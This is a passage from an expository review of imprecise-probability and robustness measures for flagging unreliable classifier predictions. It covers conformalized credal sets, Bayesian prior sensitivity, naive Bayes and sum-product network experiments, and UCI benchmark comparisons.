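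Reference distributions are the harder requirement to meet, because most data sets have only one label per input. In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) consider data that several experts have labelled. If 7 of 10 doctors see a tumour in a scan, the reference probability of a tumour is 0.7. The guarantee then applies to the distribution of expert opinions, which may differ from the truth. Huang and colleagues take their reference distributions from a larger model, so their sets cover that model's predictions, even where that model is overconfident.

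Neither source is available for a question such as whether a patient will recover, since each patient recovers or dies once. One can treat the single outcome as a distribution that gives it probability 1. But if half of the patients in a group recover at random, a set that contains this distribution 90% of the time must usually include recovery probabilities of both 0 and 1. This holds even if the group has a million patients, because the set's width now includes aleatoric uncertainty.

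Caprio and colleagues instead give each label a conformity score based on the model's probability for it, and include in the credal set every distribution whose average score reaches a threshold. The average is linear in the distribution, so the set is closed and convex, as a credal set should be. With two classes and the model's probabilities as scores, a threshold of 0.4 turns a prediction of 0.8 into [0.33, 1] and a prediction of 0.99 into [0.40, 1]. As with the decalibration method of Hofman and colleagues, the width depends only on the model's output, even far from the training data.

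They then convert the credal set into a set of labels by choosing the smallest group whose lower probability meets a required level. If that level is 0.9, an interval of [0.92, 0.97] for recovery gives "recovery" alone, while [0.6, 0.8] gives both outcomes.

### Coverage in rare regions

The conformal guarantee holds only on average over inputs. If 1% of inputs fall in a poorly sampled region, a method can miss the true distribution for all of them and still have 90% coverage, as long as it covers 90.9% of the rest. Such misses are quite likely when every set extends the same distance from the model's prediction. That distance is determined mostly by common inputs, where the model's errors are small, so it may be far too short for the rare ones.

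Calibrating the rare region separately requires calibration data from that region. With α = 0.1 and only 8 local examples, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of 8 distances, which does not exist, so the only safe output is the set of all distributions. A narrower set requires at least 9 local examples, or at least 99 for α = 0.01. Widening the interval to [0, 1] is appropriate where there are too few data. But the user has to define the region in advance, and every input is rare if the region is small enough.

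A theorem shows that when features are continuous, so that no exact input is likely to recur, no method can guarantee informative coverage at every input without assumptions about the distribution. A data set of 1,000 cases has a 0.9999 probability of missing a region that contains one in ten million inputs, and if it does, it provides no direct evidence about the label probabilities there. A method that guarantees 90% coverage in that region under every possible distribution must therefore include any given label distribution in its set nearly 90% of the time. This frequency approaches 90% as the region shrinks. The same reasoning applies around almost every input, so the guarantee requires sets that are almost uninformative.

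Informative local guarantees therefore need assumptions. The most common one is that similar inputs have similar label probabilities, which lets a method use data from nearby inputs. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) instead assumes that the credal sets are valid, meaning each contains the true label distribution for its input. This is weaker than assuming that the model predicts that distribution exactly. If the credal set for an input is valid, any group of labels with a lower probability of at least 0.9 contains the true label at least 90% of the time at that input. But the theorem implies that data alone cannot establish validity at every input, and the assumption is most doubtful where data are sparse.

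### Distributions over probabilities

Many Bayesians consider sets of probabilities unnecessary, because a single distribution over an unknown quantity, such as a recovery rate, already represents how much we know about it. With a uniform prior, observing 8 recoveries among 10 patients gives a distribution with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Observing 800 recoveries among 1,000 patients gives a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.013. A doctor who gets both the mean and the standard deviation can therefore tell whether a patient's estimated chance of recovery is based on few cases or many.

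This approach also avoids the first three problems, because it learns from data, its predictions can be evaluated with ordinary proper scores, and its probabilities need not dilate. For example, with a uniform distribution over the unknown probability of X, the probability of H stays at one half after we learn that H and X are either both true or both false.

The distribution over recovery rates itself depends on a prior, which sparse data cannot correct. The table shows the probability that the true recovery rate exceeds 0.9 under three priors that each treat recovery and death symmetrically.

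| Imaginary cases per outcome | No patients | 4 of 4 recovered | 950 of 1,000 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 1 (uniform) | 10% | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.6% | over 99.9% |

With only four patients, the choice of prior determines whether a high recovery rate is likely or almost impossible, whereas with 1,000 patients it is irrelevant. A Bayesian who reports only the 41% does not reveal this dependence on the prior.

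A uniform prior is not neutral, because it depends on how the unknown quantity is described. Someone who knows nothing about the recovery rate r also knows nothing about r², the chance that two patients both recover. Yet the probability that r² is below 1/4 is one half under a uniform distribution over r and one quarter under a uniform distribution over r². The encyclopedia credits Chandler with the general argument and adds an example from climate science, where the time that ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to its fall speed. The set of all distributions treats both descriptions alike, but observing data does not narrow the range of probabilities it gives.

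Bayesians can respond by putting a distribution over the priors. This helps when there are many related groups of patients, because data from the other groups show which priors are realistic. It doesn't solve the problem for an isolated group of four, because the new distribution also needs a prior. Users of sets face a similar regress, because they must choose which priors to include. A different choice would change the range of 0.6% to 66% given for the probability in the table.

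The two approaches also differ in how they affect decisions. A Bayesian predicts a single outcome by averaging over the distribution, so only the average matters. Expected utility therefore gives no reason to prefer a bet on a coin known to be fair to a bet on a coin of unknown bias. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often defend this by pointing out that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant when a decision is unavoidable. It becomes relevant when one can postpone the decision or gather more data. Bayesians can handle those cases by calculating the value of the extra data, but that calculation also relies on the prior.

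For small models, the disagreement is therefore partly about how to report results. A Bayesian who repeats the analysis with several priors and publishes the range of results has in effect produced a credal set. This is harder for neural networks, because the prior covers millions of weights about which nobody has an opinion. Varying the prior would show how far the network's confidence depends on it, but this usually means refitting the network for each prior.

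## Experiments that control the amount of training data

Despite these theoretical problems, a measure based on sets of probabilities may still be good at finding errors. One way to test this is to train the same kind of model on different amounts of data and check how well the measure ranks its predictions. Three experiments of this kind favour the set-based measures, but all three use small problems and vary the size of the whole training set rather than the number of examples near a particular input.

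### A simulation with known probabilities

In 2025, Detavernier and De Bock ran the most controlled of the three experiments. They invented a problem with three classes and four features, which take 2, 3, 3 and 4 values, so there are 72 possible inputs. With probability 0.7, a case comes from a structured distribution. Its classes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and each class has a typical value for every feature, which occurs 85% of the time. The features are independent within each class, as naive Bayes assumes. With probability 0.3, the case instead comes from a distribution that gives every combination of class and feature values a random probability, which violates the independence assumption and makes the task harder.

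They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 cases and tested them on 1,000. To simulate a change of population, they replaced 0%, 20% or 40% of the training distribution with another random distribution. For each of the nine combinations, they drew 100 training sets, ten from each of ten shifted distributions. They gave every test prediction seven scores. Five measure uncertainty: one minus the probability of the predicted class, the entropy of the class probabilities, and the total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble of ten models trained on resamples of the data. The other two are the global and local robustness values.

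For each score, Detavernier and De Bock plotted the accuracy of the predictions rated most reliable against the share of predictions accepted. This is an accuracy-rejection curve with the rejection axis reversed.

With 100 training cases and no shift, the robustness values were competitive with the uncertainty measures. As the training set shrank, the uncertainty curves fell while the robustness curves stayed relatively high. Shift also widened the difference, especially with small training sets. The robustness curves dropped considerably only in the most extreme condition, 25 cases and 40% shift. Local robustness did slightly better on small training sets without shift, and global robustness did better on small training sets with shift. The robustness curves also varied less between training sets, which matters to a user who has only one. The results appear only as curves, so the size of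 the advantage is hard to judge.

Only the sample size changes in this design, so the decline of the uncertainty measures without shift must come from the smaller samples. The effect of shift is harder to interpret because shift in this simulation also leaves the model with fewer useful examples. If the shifted distribution is about as even as the random part of the test distribution, 40% shift reduces the structured share of the training data from 70% to 42%. A training set of 25 then has about 10 structured cases instead of 17, spread over three classes.

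### Why robustness may have held up better

Detavernier and De Bock say they want to better understand why robustness works well and in which contexts. Rare feature values are one likely reason it works. If the random part is roughly even, a less common value of the four-valued feature occurs with the rarest class in about 3.4% of cases. A training set of 25 has no such case 42% of the time, compared with 3% for a training set of 100. Small training sets therefore produce many of the zero counts that can make naive Bayes overconfident.

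The next example shows how this can distort a ranking. Classes A and B each have ten training cases with two yes-or-no features. For the first input, the first feature's value occurs once in A and never in B, and the second feature's value occurs five times in each class. For the second input, each feature's value occurs eight times in A and twice in B. The table gives the probability of A and the local robustness of the prediction for two values of the smoothing constant α.

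| Input | Probability, α = 0.01 | Probability, α = 1 | Robustness, α = 0.01 | Robustness, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (a single case favours A) | 0.990 | 0.667 | 0.070 | 0.050 |
| Second (many cases favour A) | 0.941 | 0.900 | 0.284 | 0.249 |

With little smoothing, the model is more confident about the first input, although only one training case supports it. Local robustness ranks the second input higher with either value of α. The ordinary probability also ranks it higher when α = 1, so the choice of smoothing may explain part of the result.

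Detavernier and De Bock chose the α that gave the highest accuracy in cross-validation. In the example, the model predicts A for both inputs with either α, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them. With 25 training cases, cross-validated accuracy can change only in steps of four percentage points, so many values of α are likely to tie. Tuning α by log loss, which heavily penalises confident errors, might have improved the uncertainty measures. A fair test of robustness should include a baseline tuned this way.

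The way the simulation generates cases may also have favored global robustness. If the classes mostly have different typical values, the input with all four typical values of the largest class has a probability of about 0.15, and the best possible classifier would be right about it 98% of the time. Inputs that fit no class come mostly from the random part. Each is rare, and even the best classifier would be right about them only around half the time. Global robustness is low for inputs to which the model assigns a low probability, and in this simulation those are often the difficult ones. In other problems a rare input can be easy to classify, as when a patient has an unusual disease with unmistakable symptoms.

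All nine conditions use the same test distribution, whose random part was drawn only once, so the 100 training sets show how much the results vary between samples from this one problem, but not between problems. Most of the data also fit naive Bayes exactly, which is unusual for real features. *Robustness and uncertainty*, a later paper by the same researchers, found no clear winner between the two approaches on real data without shift.

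Detavernier and De Bock could also have measured overconfidence directly, since the simulation's true probabilities are known. They report only how well each score ranks predictions, so their results don't show how far the model's probabilities were from the true ones in any condition.

### Handwritten digits

In an earlier experiment with real images, Mauá and colleagues (2017) trained sum-product networks to recognise handwritten digits. They used 70 images of each digit, at 20 by 30 pixels. They repeatedly split the images at random, training on either 50% (about 35 images per digit) or 20% (about 14) and testing on the rest.

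For each prediction, they compared the robustness value with the gap between the two highest class probabilities. The table gives the results for the 50-50 splits, where overall accuracy was 99.31%.

| | Robustness, correct | Robustness, wrong | Gap, correct | Gap, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0363 | 0.0029 | 0.0909 | 0.0880 |
| Mean | 0.0369 | 0.0043 | 0.0976 | 0.1042 |
| Maximum | 0.1524 | 0.0199 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |

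Median robustness was about 12 times higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. The median gap was almost the same for both, and the mean gap was slightly larger for wrong predictions. No wrong prediction had a robustness value above 0.0199, which is well below the median for correct ones. Rejecting every prediction with robustness at or below 0.0199 would have removed all the errors and fewer than half of the correct predictions.

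However, there were very few errors. Each split left 350 of the 700 images for testing, so an accuracy of 99.31% means about 2.4 errors per split. Repeating the split makes the result depend less on one lucky division, and 100 repeats would give about 240 errors. But these errors would all come from the same 700 images, and probably from a small number of them. An image that the network always misclassifies would be in the test half of about half the splits, so five such images would be enough to produce all the errors. Testing whether robustness would also be low for other kinds of unclear handwriting would require new images, not more repeats.

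The 20-80 splits may be more informative, because they have less training data and 560 test images. Mauá and colleagues plot accuracy below each robustness threshold for both kinds of split, but their summary figures are for the 50-50 splits.

These networks were also probably not overconfident. Two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so if they differ by 0.0909, the larger is at most 0.545. With the largest gap, 0.3333, it is at most 0.667. If the gaps are between ordinary class probabilities, the networks never gave a digit a probability above 0.667, although they were right more than 99% of the time, which would make them strongly underconfident. The experiment is good evidence that robustness can be used to find errors that the gap misses, but Mauá and colleagues introduce their method as a response to overconfident classification, which is a different problem from underconfidence.

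### A display with broken segments

Unlike the digit experiment, the 2020 experiment by Mattei and colleagues used imprecise Dirichlet intervals, which depend on counts. They simulated a digital display that forms each digit by lighting some of seven segments. Each segment that should light up fails with a fixed probability of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and segments that should be dark stay dark. The model's task is to infer from the lit segments which ones the control unit switched on.

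The models were trained on 10, 15, 20, 50 or 100 displays and tested on 140. The precise model is a logical circuit that allows only valid digits, with a probability on each branch. The credal version replaces these probabilities with intervals, using s = 1, and leaves a segment undecided if the interval for its probability of being on includes one half.

Mattei and colleagues then compared the precise model's accuracy on segments that the credal version decided and segments that it left undecided. On decided segments, accuracy stayed very close to 100% even with high failure rates. More failures mainly reduced the share of decided segments. A similar test on whole digits, using training sets of at least 20, also separated easy cases from hard ones.

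They also scored the two models against each other with a measure called u80, which counts an undecided segment as 0.8 of a correct answer. The scores in their plots lie roughly between 0.75 and 1, and the credal version tended to beat the precise one when failures were common. The size of this advantage depends on the 0.8. The precise model's prior belongs to the credal set, so the two models agree whenever the credal version decides. The difference between their scores is therefore

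(share undecided) × (0.8 − precise model's accuracy on undecided segments).

For example, if 30% of segments are undecided and the precise model gets 60% of them right, the credal version scores 0.06 higher. The difference falls to 0.015 if the reward for indecision is 0.65, and the credal version scores 0.03 lower if the reward is 0.5. The comparison of decided and undecided segments is stronger evidence because it does not depend on this reward.

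Indecision has other causes besides a lack of data. Suppose the six outer segments are lit and the middle one is dark. The digit is either a 0, or an 8 whose middle segment has failed. If all digits are equally common and each segment fails with probability p, the true probability that the middle segment should be on is p/(1 + p). This is 0.05 when 5% of segments fail and 0.29 when 40% do. An interval around 0.29 is much more likely to reach one half than an equally wide interval around 0.05. More failures can therefore increase indecision even if the intervals are no wider.

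The algorithm can also leave segments undecided. Branches of this circuit share parts, and for such circuits the method of Mattei and colleagues may return wider intervals than the credal set implies. An exact calculation might have decided some of these segments.

### Small training sets and locally sparse data

When a model is trained on 25 cases, nearly every prediction is based on little data, so anyone training it already has reason to be cautious. Scarcity is harder to notice when it affects only parts of a large training set, the problem that concerned both Conaty and colleagues and Villanueva Llerena and Mauá.

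None of the three experiments compares the amount of training data near each test input with the errors there. Each accuracy curve in the simulation ranks predictions from models trained on the same number of cases. A score that depended only on the size of the training set would be the same for all 1,000 test predictions, so it would rank them no better than chance. The robustness values must therefore reflect differences between inputs. Some of these are probably differences in local data, since at least 47 of the 72 possible inputs have no exact match in a training set of 25. But near-ties between classes also lower robustness, and the published curves do not separate the two effects.

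The display experiment has the same limitation, although its intervals depend on local counts. If all ten digits are equally common, a training set of 10 displays will be missing an average of 3.5 digits, while a training set of 50 will rarely be missing any. Comparing results for digits that are in the training set with results for those that are not would test the effect of local scarcity, but Mattei and colleagues report averages over all test displays.

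A study that did not vary the amount of data gives stronger evidence about individual inputs. De Campos (2018), in *(Some) Machine Learning with (some) Imprecise Probabilities*, reports that Corani and colleagues applied the naive credal classifier to 4,500 images of 24 textures, such as carpet and wood. It returned a single class for 95% of the images, and ordinary naive Bayes classified 94% of these correctly. For the other 5%, the predicted class depended on the prior. Naive Bayes classified only 56% of these images correctly, yet it gave about half of its predictions for them a probability above 0.9.

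A prediction can depend on the prior because two classes are nearly tied or because the relevant counts are small. Small counts were probably the main cause in the half of the group where the model gave one class a probability above 0.9, since a near-tie is an unlikely explanation there. But the 56% accuracy is for the whole group, and it would be the same if the confident half were 90% correct and the other half 22%. The result therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the model is overconfident where counts are small.

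A direct test would reduce the number of training cases in one region, for example from 500 to 50 to 5, and replace them with cases from elsewhere to keep the total fixed. The test inputs from that region would stay the same. Imprecise Dirichlet intervals should widen there, and robustness values should fall, because the model would assign those inputs a lower probability. A second test would multiply the whole training set by 100 and leave its proportions unchanged. The intervals should become much narrower, but the robustness values should stay about the same. Together, the tests would show whether a score depends on the number of relevant cases or only on their share of the training set.

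## Benchmark tests on tabular data

Most of the evidence on set-based measures comes from public tabular data sets, because experimenters can rarely control how much data surrounds an input. Nobody knows the true probabilities behind these data sets, so the tests cannot measure the error in a model's probability at a single input. They can show whether a measure detects wrong predictions across many real problems, and whether it detects any that the model's own probability misses.

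### Undecided cases and the accuracy of naive Bayes

In 2008, Corani and Zaffalon compared naive Bayes with the naive credal classifier on 18 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection that most later studies also use. They split each data set in half for training and testing, and deleted 5% of the feature values at random. One version of their credal classifier ignores deleted values, as naive Bayes does, so it returns several classes only when the prediction depends on the prior.

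On average, this version returned a single class for 91% of the test cases and left the other 9% undecided. Naive Bayes classified 83.2% of the decided cases correctly, but only 48.4% of the undecided ones. It did worse on the undecided cases in all 18 data sets. According to *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, this observation inspired the later work on robustness values. The table shows six of the data sets.

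| Data set | Undecided | Accuracy of naive Bayes, decided | Accuracy of naive Bayes, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 47.9% | 80.4% | 53.6% |
| Monks-2 | 13.4% | 63.4% | 54.6% |
| SPECT | 9.2% | 79.3% | 44% |
| Letter | 8.4% | 77.0% | 22.0% |
| Pendigits | 3.7% | 89.5% | 26.7% |
| Spambase | 0.5% | 89.4% | 31% |

Glass has by far the most undecided cases because it has only about 100 training cases spread across many classes. Spambase has 1,300 training cases for two classes, and almost every prediction is decided.

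The drop in accuracy does not prove that the credal set is useful, because any classifier has difficulty when the classes are almost equally probable. With two classes, the credal classifier is undecided when its probability interval contains one half. Corani and Zaffalon point out that if every interval had the same width, naive Bayes could produce the same result by abstaining whenever the probability of its predicted class fell below some threshold.

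They therefore also compared predictions with similar probabilities. Across all the data sets, naive Bayes gave 62% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. The credal classifier left 1.5% of these confident predictions undecided. Naive Bayes was right on 54% of the undecided ones and 94% of the rest, whereas a model calibrated in both groups would have been right more than 90% of the time in each. The credal classifier also decided some near-ties. On Spambase, it returned one class for about 40% of the cases to which naive Bayes gave a probability between 0.50 and 0.55.

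This is strong evidence that dependence on the prior reveals overconfidence that the probability alone does not. Too little smoothing is an unlikely explanation, since Corani and Zaffalon used Laplace smoothing, one of the more cautious choices. But the credal classifier flags only about a tenth of the confident errors. Among 1,000 predictions with a probability above 0.9, it would be undecided on about 15, of which 7 would be wrong, and about 59 of the other 985 would also be wrong.

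Averaging over 100 runs makes the figures for individual data sets look more certain than they are, because all the runs use the same split into training and test cases and differ only in which values are missing. SPECT has 267 cases, so its 44% comes from about 12 undecided cases in each run. The results agree across all 18 data sets, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

A more cautious version of the classifier allows for every possible value of a missing entry. It left 67% of the cases undecided. Naive Bayes classified 74.2% of those correctly, compared with 92.2% of the decided cases. Being undecided is a much weaker sign of error when missing values also widen the set of probabilities.

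### Scoring a set of classes against a single guess

When the credal classifier is undecided on a case in the Letter data, it returns an average of 2.7 of the 26 letters, and the correct letter is among them 57.7% of the time. On these cases, naive Bayes names one letter and is right 22.0% of the time. Which classifier does better depends on how much a correct set is worth compared with a correct single letter.

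Discounted accuracy, a common way to score set-valued predictions, gives a set of k classes a score of 1/k if it contains the correct class and 0 otherwise. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011), in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*, justify it with a betting game. A bookmaker accepts bets on single classes only and pays 1 if the class is correct, so a credal classifier must pick one class from its set, possibly at random. If it picks every class with equal probability, its expected payoff is 1/k whichever class in the set is correct. Any other strategy has an expected payoff below 1/k when the class it is least likely to pick is correct.

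By this standard, the undecided answers for the Letter data score about 57.7/2.7, or 21%, almost the same as naive Bayes's 22%. With two classes, an undecided answer always contains both and scores 50%. Eight of the 18 data sets have two classes, and the average accuracy of naive Bayes on their undecided cases was also 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

Discounted accuracy does not reward a classifier for indicating that it is uncertain. Zaffalon and colleagues illustrate this with two physicians, one who always lists every possible disease and one who names a disease at random. Both get the same score on average, although only the first tells the patient that the diagnosis is unknown.

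Their solution takes account of how much the evaluator dislikes risk. A random guess between two classes scores either 0 or 1, whereas naming both always scores 0.5. A risk-averse person prefers the certain 0.5 and may value it at, say, 0.65 or 0.8. As in the display experiment, the credal classifier scores higher than the precise model if this value exceeds the precise model's accuracy on undecided cases, which ranged from 31% to 64% across the eight two-class data sets. The credal classifier would score higher on four of them at a value of 0.5 and on all eight at 0.65, though very narrowly on one.

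Which method scores best therefore depends partly on the evaluator's preferences, so *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the balance between accuracy and precision. Zaffalon and colleagues show that the advantage of credal classifiers shrinks as predictions accumulate. A thousand random guesses between two classes will almost always include between 450 and 550 correct ones, so there is little risk of an unusually low score. A patient who gets a single diagnosis has more reason to value the answer "either" than a hospital that looks only at its yearly total of correct diagnoses.

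### Early applications of robustness values

Ranking predictions by robustness avoids the question of how to score a set-valued prediction. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for MAP Inference in Graphical Models* (De Bock, de Campos and Antonucci, 2014) tested robustness values on 18 UCI data sets and found that naive Bayes was generally more accurate on predictions with higher values. In another test, a model predicted which of 23 facial muscle movements were present in photographs of posed expressions. The median robustness fell steadily as the number of mistakes per face rose from zero to four.

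De Bock and colleagues did not compare robustness with the model's own probability. Confident predictions usually take a larger perturbation to overturn, so robustness would correlate with accuracy even if it added no information to that probability.

In 2018, Conaty and colleagues used robustness to decide which of several sum-product networks should make a prediction. If one network's prediction had robustness below a threshold, the case passed to the next network in a cascade. On 46 UCI data sets, cascades were generally more accurate than their first network alone.

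That comparison can favour the cascade for reasons unrelated to robustness. In some of the cascades, the first network was equivalent to naive Bayes and the second was much more accurate. On one data set of chess endgames, their accuracies were 54% and 92%, so passing random cases to the second network would also have helped. Conaty and colleagues also found a gain where the two networks were about equally accurate, which is more meaningful. But they did not test a cascade that passes on cases with a low class probability, so the gain might come from combining two models rather than from the robustness value.

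*Robustness in Sum-Product Networks with Continuous and Categorical Data* (de Wit, de Campos and colleagues, 2019) compared robustness with the probability of the most probable class on a data set of online purchases, some of them fraudulent. Robustness separated easy cases from hard ones better. However, this is a single data set, and later comparisons on many data sets had mixed results.

### Robustness against entropy on 14 data sets

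In December 2025, *Robustness and uncertainty* compared the global and local robustness of naive Bayes predictions with five measures of uncertainty on 14 UCI data sets. Detavernier and De Bock removed the continuous features, trained on 60% of the cases unless a data set came with its own test set, and computed the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The table compares robustness with the entropy of the class probabilities, which gives the same ranking as the highest class probability when there are two classes.

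| Data set | Features | Entropy | Global robustness | Local robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECT Heart | 22 | 0.946 | 0.574 | 0.892 |
| Adult | 7 | 0.930 | 0.769 | 0.907 |
| Solar Flare (larger set) | 10 | 0.860 | 0.869 | 0.893 |
| Student Performance (maths) | 29 | 0.943 | 0.921 | 0.947 |
| Student Performance (Portuguese) | 29 | 0.890 | 0.895 | 0.928 |
| Average of all 14 | | 0.880 | 0.821 | 0.878 |

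Neither approach was better on every data set. Global robustness beat entropy on 3 data sets and local robustness on 6. Most of the differences were small, but global robustness failed badly on SPECT.

The formula for global robustness is a plausible cause, because it depends on how probable the input is as well as on how far the predicted class leads. With many features, the probability of the input can vary so much that it outweighs the effect of the lead.

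Suppose there are 22 yes-or-no features and two equally common classes, and that in the class the model does not predict, each feature has its usual value with probability 0.9. One input has 22 usual values, and another has 16 usual and 6 unusual values. For both inputs, the model's odds for the predicted class are 3 to 2.

| Input | Top class probability | Global robustness | Local robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
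| 22 usual values | 0.6 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| 16 usual and 6 unusual values | 0.6 | 0.00000005 | 0.005 |

Global robustness is about half a million times lower for the rare input, while local robustness is only three times lower. Even if the model were certain about the rare input, the input's global robustness would be only five times higher, so ranking such data by global robustness is practically the same as ranking them by rarity.

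This explains why global robustness makes little use of the class probabilities, but it doesn't fully explain the result on SPECT. A ranking unrelated to errors has an expected area equal to the classifier's accuracy. Entropy's area was 0.946, which even a perfect ranking could reach only if that accuracy was at least about 0.69. Global robustness had an area of 0.574, so it did worse than a random order. The classifier must have been wrong more often on inputs to which it assigned a high probability than on those to which it assigned a low one.

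The number of features does not predict the failure either. Both Student Performance sets have 29 features, and global robustness did almost as well as entropy on one and slightly better on the other. Adult has only 7 features but the second-largest loss. Performance seems to depend instead on whether the rare inputs in a data set are hard to classify. The SPECT data are heart scans labelled normal or abnormal. Perhaps a badly diseased heart shows many abnormal features in an unusual combination, which would make the scan both rare and easy to classify.

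A rare combination of feature values can still be well supported by the training data. Naive Bayes learns about each feature separately, so it may have seen hundreds of examples of each value without ever seeing them all together. The naive credal classifier takes this into account because its intervals depend on the count of each value within each class. In the 2008 experiment, it did identify SPECT cases on which naive Bayes was unreliable. That result is not directly comparable with the one in Detavernier and De Bock's 2026 study, because the 2008 data set had 267 cases and the 2026 study lists 428.

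### Combining the two rankings

Detavernier and De Bock also tested a hybrid ranking. Robustness and entropy have different scales, so they averaged a case's positions in the two rankings instead of the values themselves:

h = γ·(position by uncertainty) + (1 − γ)·(position by robustness).

The least reliable case is in position 1 of each ranking, and cases with the lowest h are rejected first. With γ = 0.5, for example, a case in position 10 of one ranking and 200 of the other gets h = 105, so it is rejected before a case in position 120 of both. The researchers chose the γ that gave the largest area on the training set.

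The hybrid of entropy and global robustness beat both of its components on 8 of the 14 data sets. On SPECT, the chosen γ was 0.99, so the hybrid gave global robustness almost no weight and matched entropy. The hybrid's average area over all the data sets was 0.884, compared with 0.880 for entropy alone. All of this net gain comes from three data sets, the two Solar Flare sets and the Portuguese Student Performance set. When Detavernier and De Bock replaced entropy with the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble, neither the hybrid nor the uncertainty measure alone was clearly better.

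Choosing γ on the training set probably worsens the hybrid's performance. Naive Bayes makes some of its worst errors when a case has a feature value that never occurred in its true class during training. This cannot happen with a training case, because the case itself counts as an occurrence. Entropy may therefore look more reliable on the training set than it is on new cases. On the Portuguese Student Performance set, local robustness alone had an area of 0.928, but its hybrid with entropy, which gave entropy a weight of 0.77, reached only 0.909. Choosing γ on held-out cases would avoid the problem.

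### Naive Bayes and generative forests

*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (September 2026) used 11 data sets and repeated the training and testing ten times. For naive Bayes classifiers and generative forests of 25 trees, it tested three robustness values, which differ in the shape of the perturbation, and six measures of uncertainty. Three of these six measures again come from an ensemble of ten models. The next two tables show the average area and the average accuracy, in percent, after rejecting 10%, 75% or 90% of the predictions.

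| Naive Bayes | Area | 10% rejected | 75% rejected | 90% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, chi-squared | 0.884 | 82.2 | 91.6 | 93.1 |
| Robustness, ε-contamination | 0.881 | 82.1 | 91.2 | 92.6 |
| Robustness, total variation | 0.877 | 82.0 | 90.5 | 91.7 |
| Ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.882 | 82.5 | 91.3 | 92.3 |
| Ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 0.877 | 81.9 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Model's own top probability | 0.879 | 82.2 | 91.1 | 91.6 |

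| Generative forests | Area | 10% rejected | 75% rejected | 90% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, chi-squared | 0.880 | 83.9 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| Robustness, ε-contamination | 0.878 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 90.2 |
| Robustness, total variation | 0.880 | 84.0 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| Ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.871 | 84.1 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| Ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 0.877 | 83.7 | 89.9 | 91.7 |
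| Model's own top probability | 0.842 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 81.4 |

For naive Bayes, the best robustness value scores only slightly higher than the best uncertainty measure (0.884 against 0.882), and one robustness value does worse than the model's own probability. Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best measure, partly because some of the differences are so small.

For the forests, the model's own probability is clearly worse. The 10% of predictions with the highest probabilities were right only 81.4% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the top 90%.

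One possible reason is that each leaf in the forests uses the raw frequencies of its training cases, with no smoothing. Small leaves therefore often give classes and feature values a probability of 0 or 1. An unusual input may then get a probability of 0 from most of the trees, so that one or two small leaves determine the prediction and make it nearly certain.

Robustness can partly correct for this, although the method leaves the frequencies inside the leaves fixed. In each tree, only one leaf can give a given input a positive probability, because every other leaf rules out at least one of the input's values. Contamination lowers the branch weights that lead to leaves favouring the predicted class and raises those that lead to leaves favouring a rival. The effect is greatest on little-used branches. If a leaf favouring a rival lies behind two branches with weights of 0.1, a contamination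 of ε = 0.1 raises each weight to 0.19 and makes the leaf count 3.6 times as much. The same contamination makes a leaf favouring the predicted class behind two branches with weights of 0.9 count 0.81 times as much. A prediction is therefore fragile if a tree supports a rival class through a branch that few training cases reached. But if every tree that favours a class favours the same one, no contamination below ε = 1 can overturn the prediction, even if only one small leaf supports it.

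The epistemic measure, which captures ensemble disagreement, was best at identifying the most reliable forest predictions. After 90% of the predictions were rejected, its accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 90.5% for the best robustness value, and it had the highest accuracy on 6 of the 11 data sets. Few test cases remain at this rejection rate, however. The smaller Solar Flare set, for example, has about 129 in each run, so only 13 are left, and one error changes the accuracy by almost 8 points.

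The methods also differ in how much computation they need. The model's own probability needs none beyond the prediction itself. An ensemble requires training ten more models, which is trivial for naive Bayes but means another 250 trees for these forests. Someone who has the model but not the training data cannot build one. A robustness value needs no retraining. Each step of the bisection takes one pass through the model per rival class, and twenty steps locate the value to within a millionth.

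### How much robustness adds to the model's own probability

These results suggest that robustness adds information, and that the amount depends on how good the model's probabilities are. For smoothed naive Bayes, it adds little. Sending the least reliable 10% of predictions to an expert leaves an accuracy of 82.2% on the rest, whether reliability is measured by the best robustness value or by the model's own probability. The difference in accuracy grows to 1.5 points when only a tenth of the predictions remain.

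The gain for forests is much larger, but it may reflect a weak baseline. Smoothing the frequencies in the leaves could make the top probability more reliable with almost no extra work, and the 2026 study does not test this. The "best" robustness value was also chosen from three after the results were known, whereas a user would have to choose the perturbation beforehand. The chi-squared version did best for naive Bayes but not for forests.

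The hybrid ranking and the 2008 comparison of predictions with similar probabilities are more direct evidence, because both test what a set-based measure adds once the probability is known. The hybrid gained 0.004 in average area. In the 2008 experiment, accuracy fell from 94% to 54%, but among confident predictions the drop affected only 1.5% of cases. A large effect confined to a few inputs will barely change an average over all inputs.

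### Random test splits and rare regions

A random split draws the test cases from the same population as the training cases, so inputs that are rare in one are rare in the other. If a region contains one input in a thousand, a test set of 400 cases has a 67% chance of including none from that region. If one does appear, it counts for only a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy. An uncertainty measure could therefore fail on every such input and still have an excellent accuracy-rejection curve.

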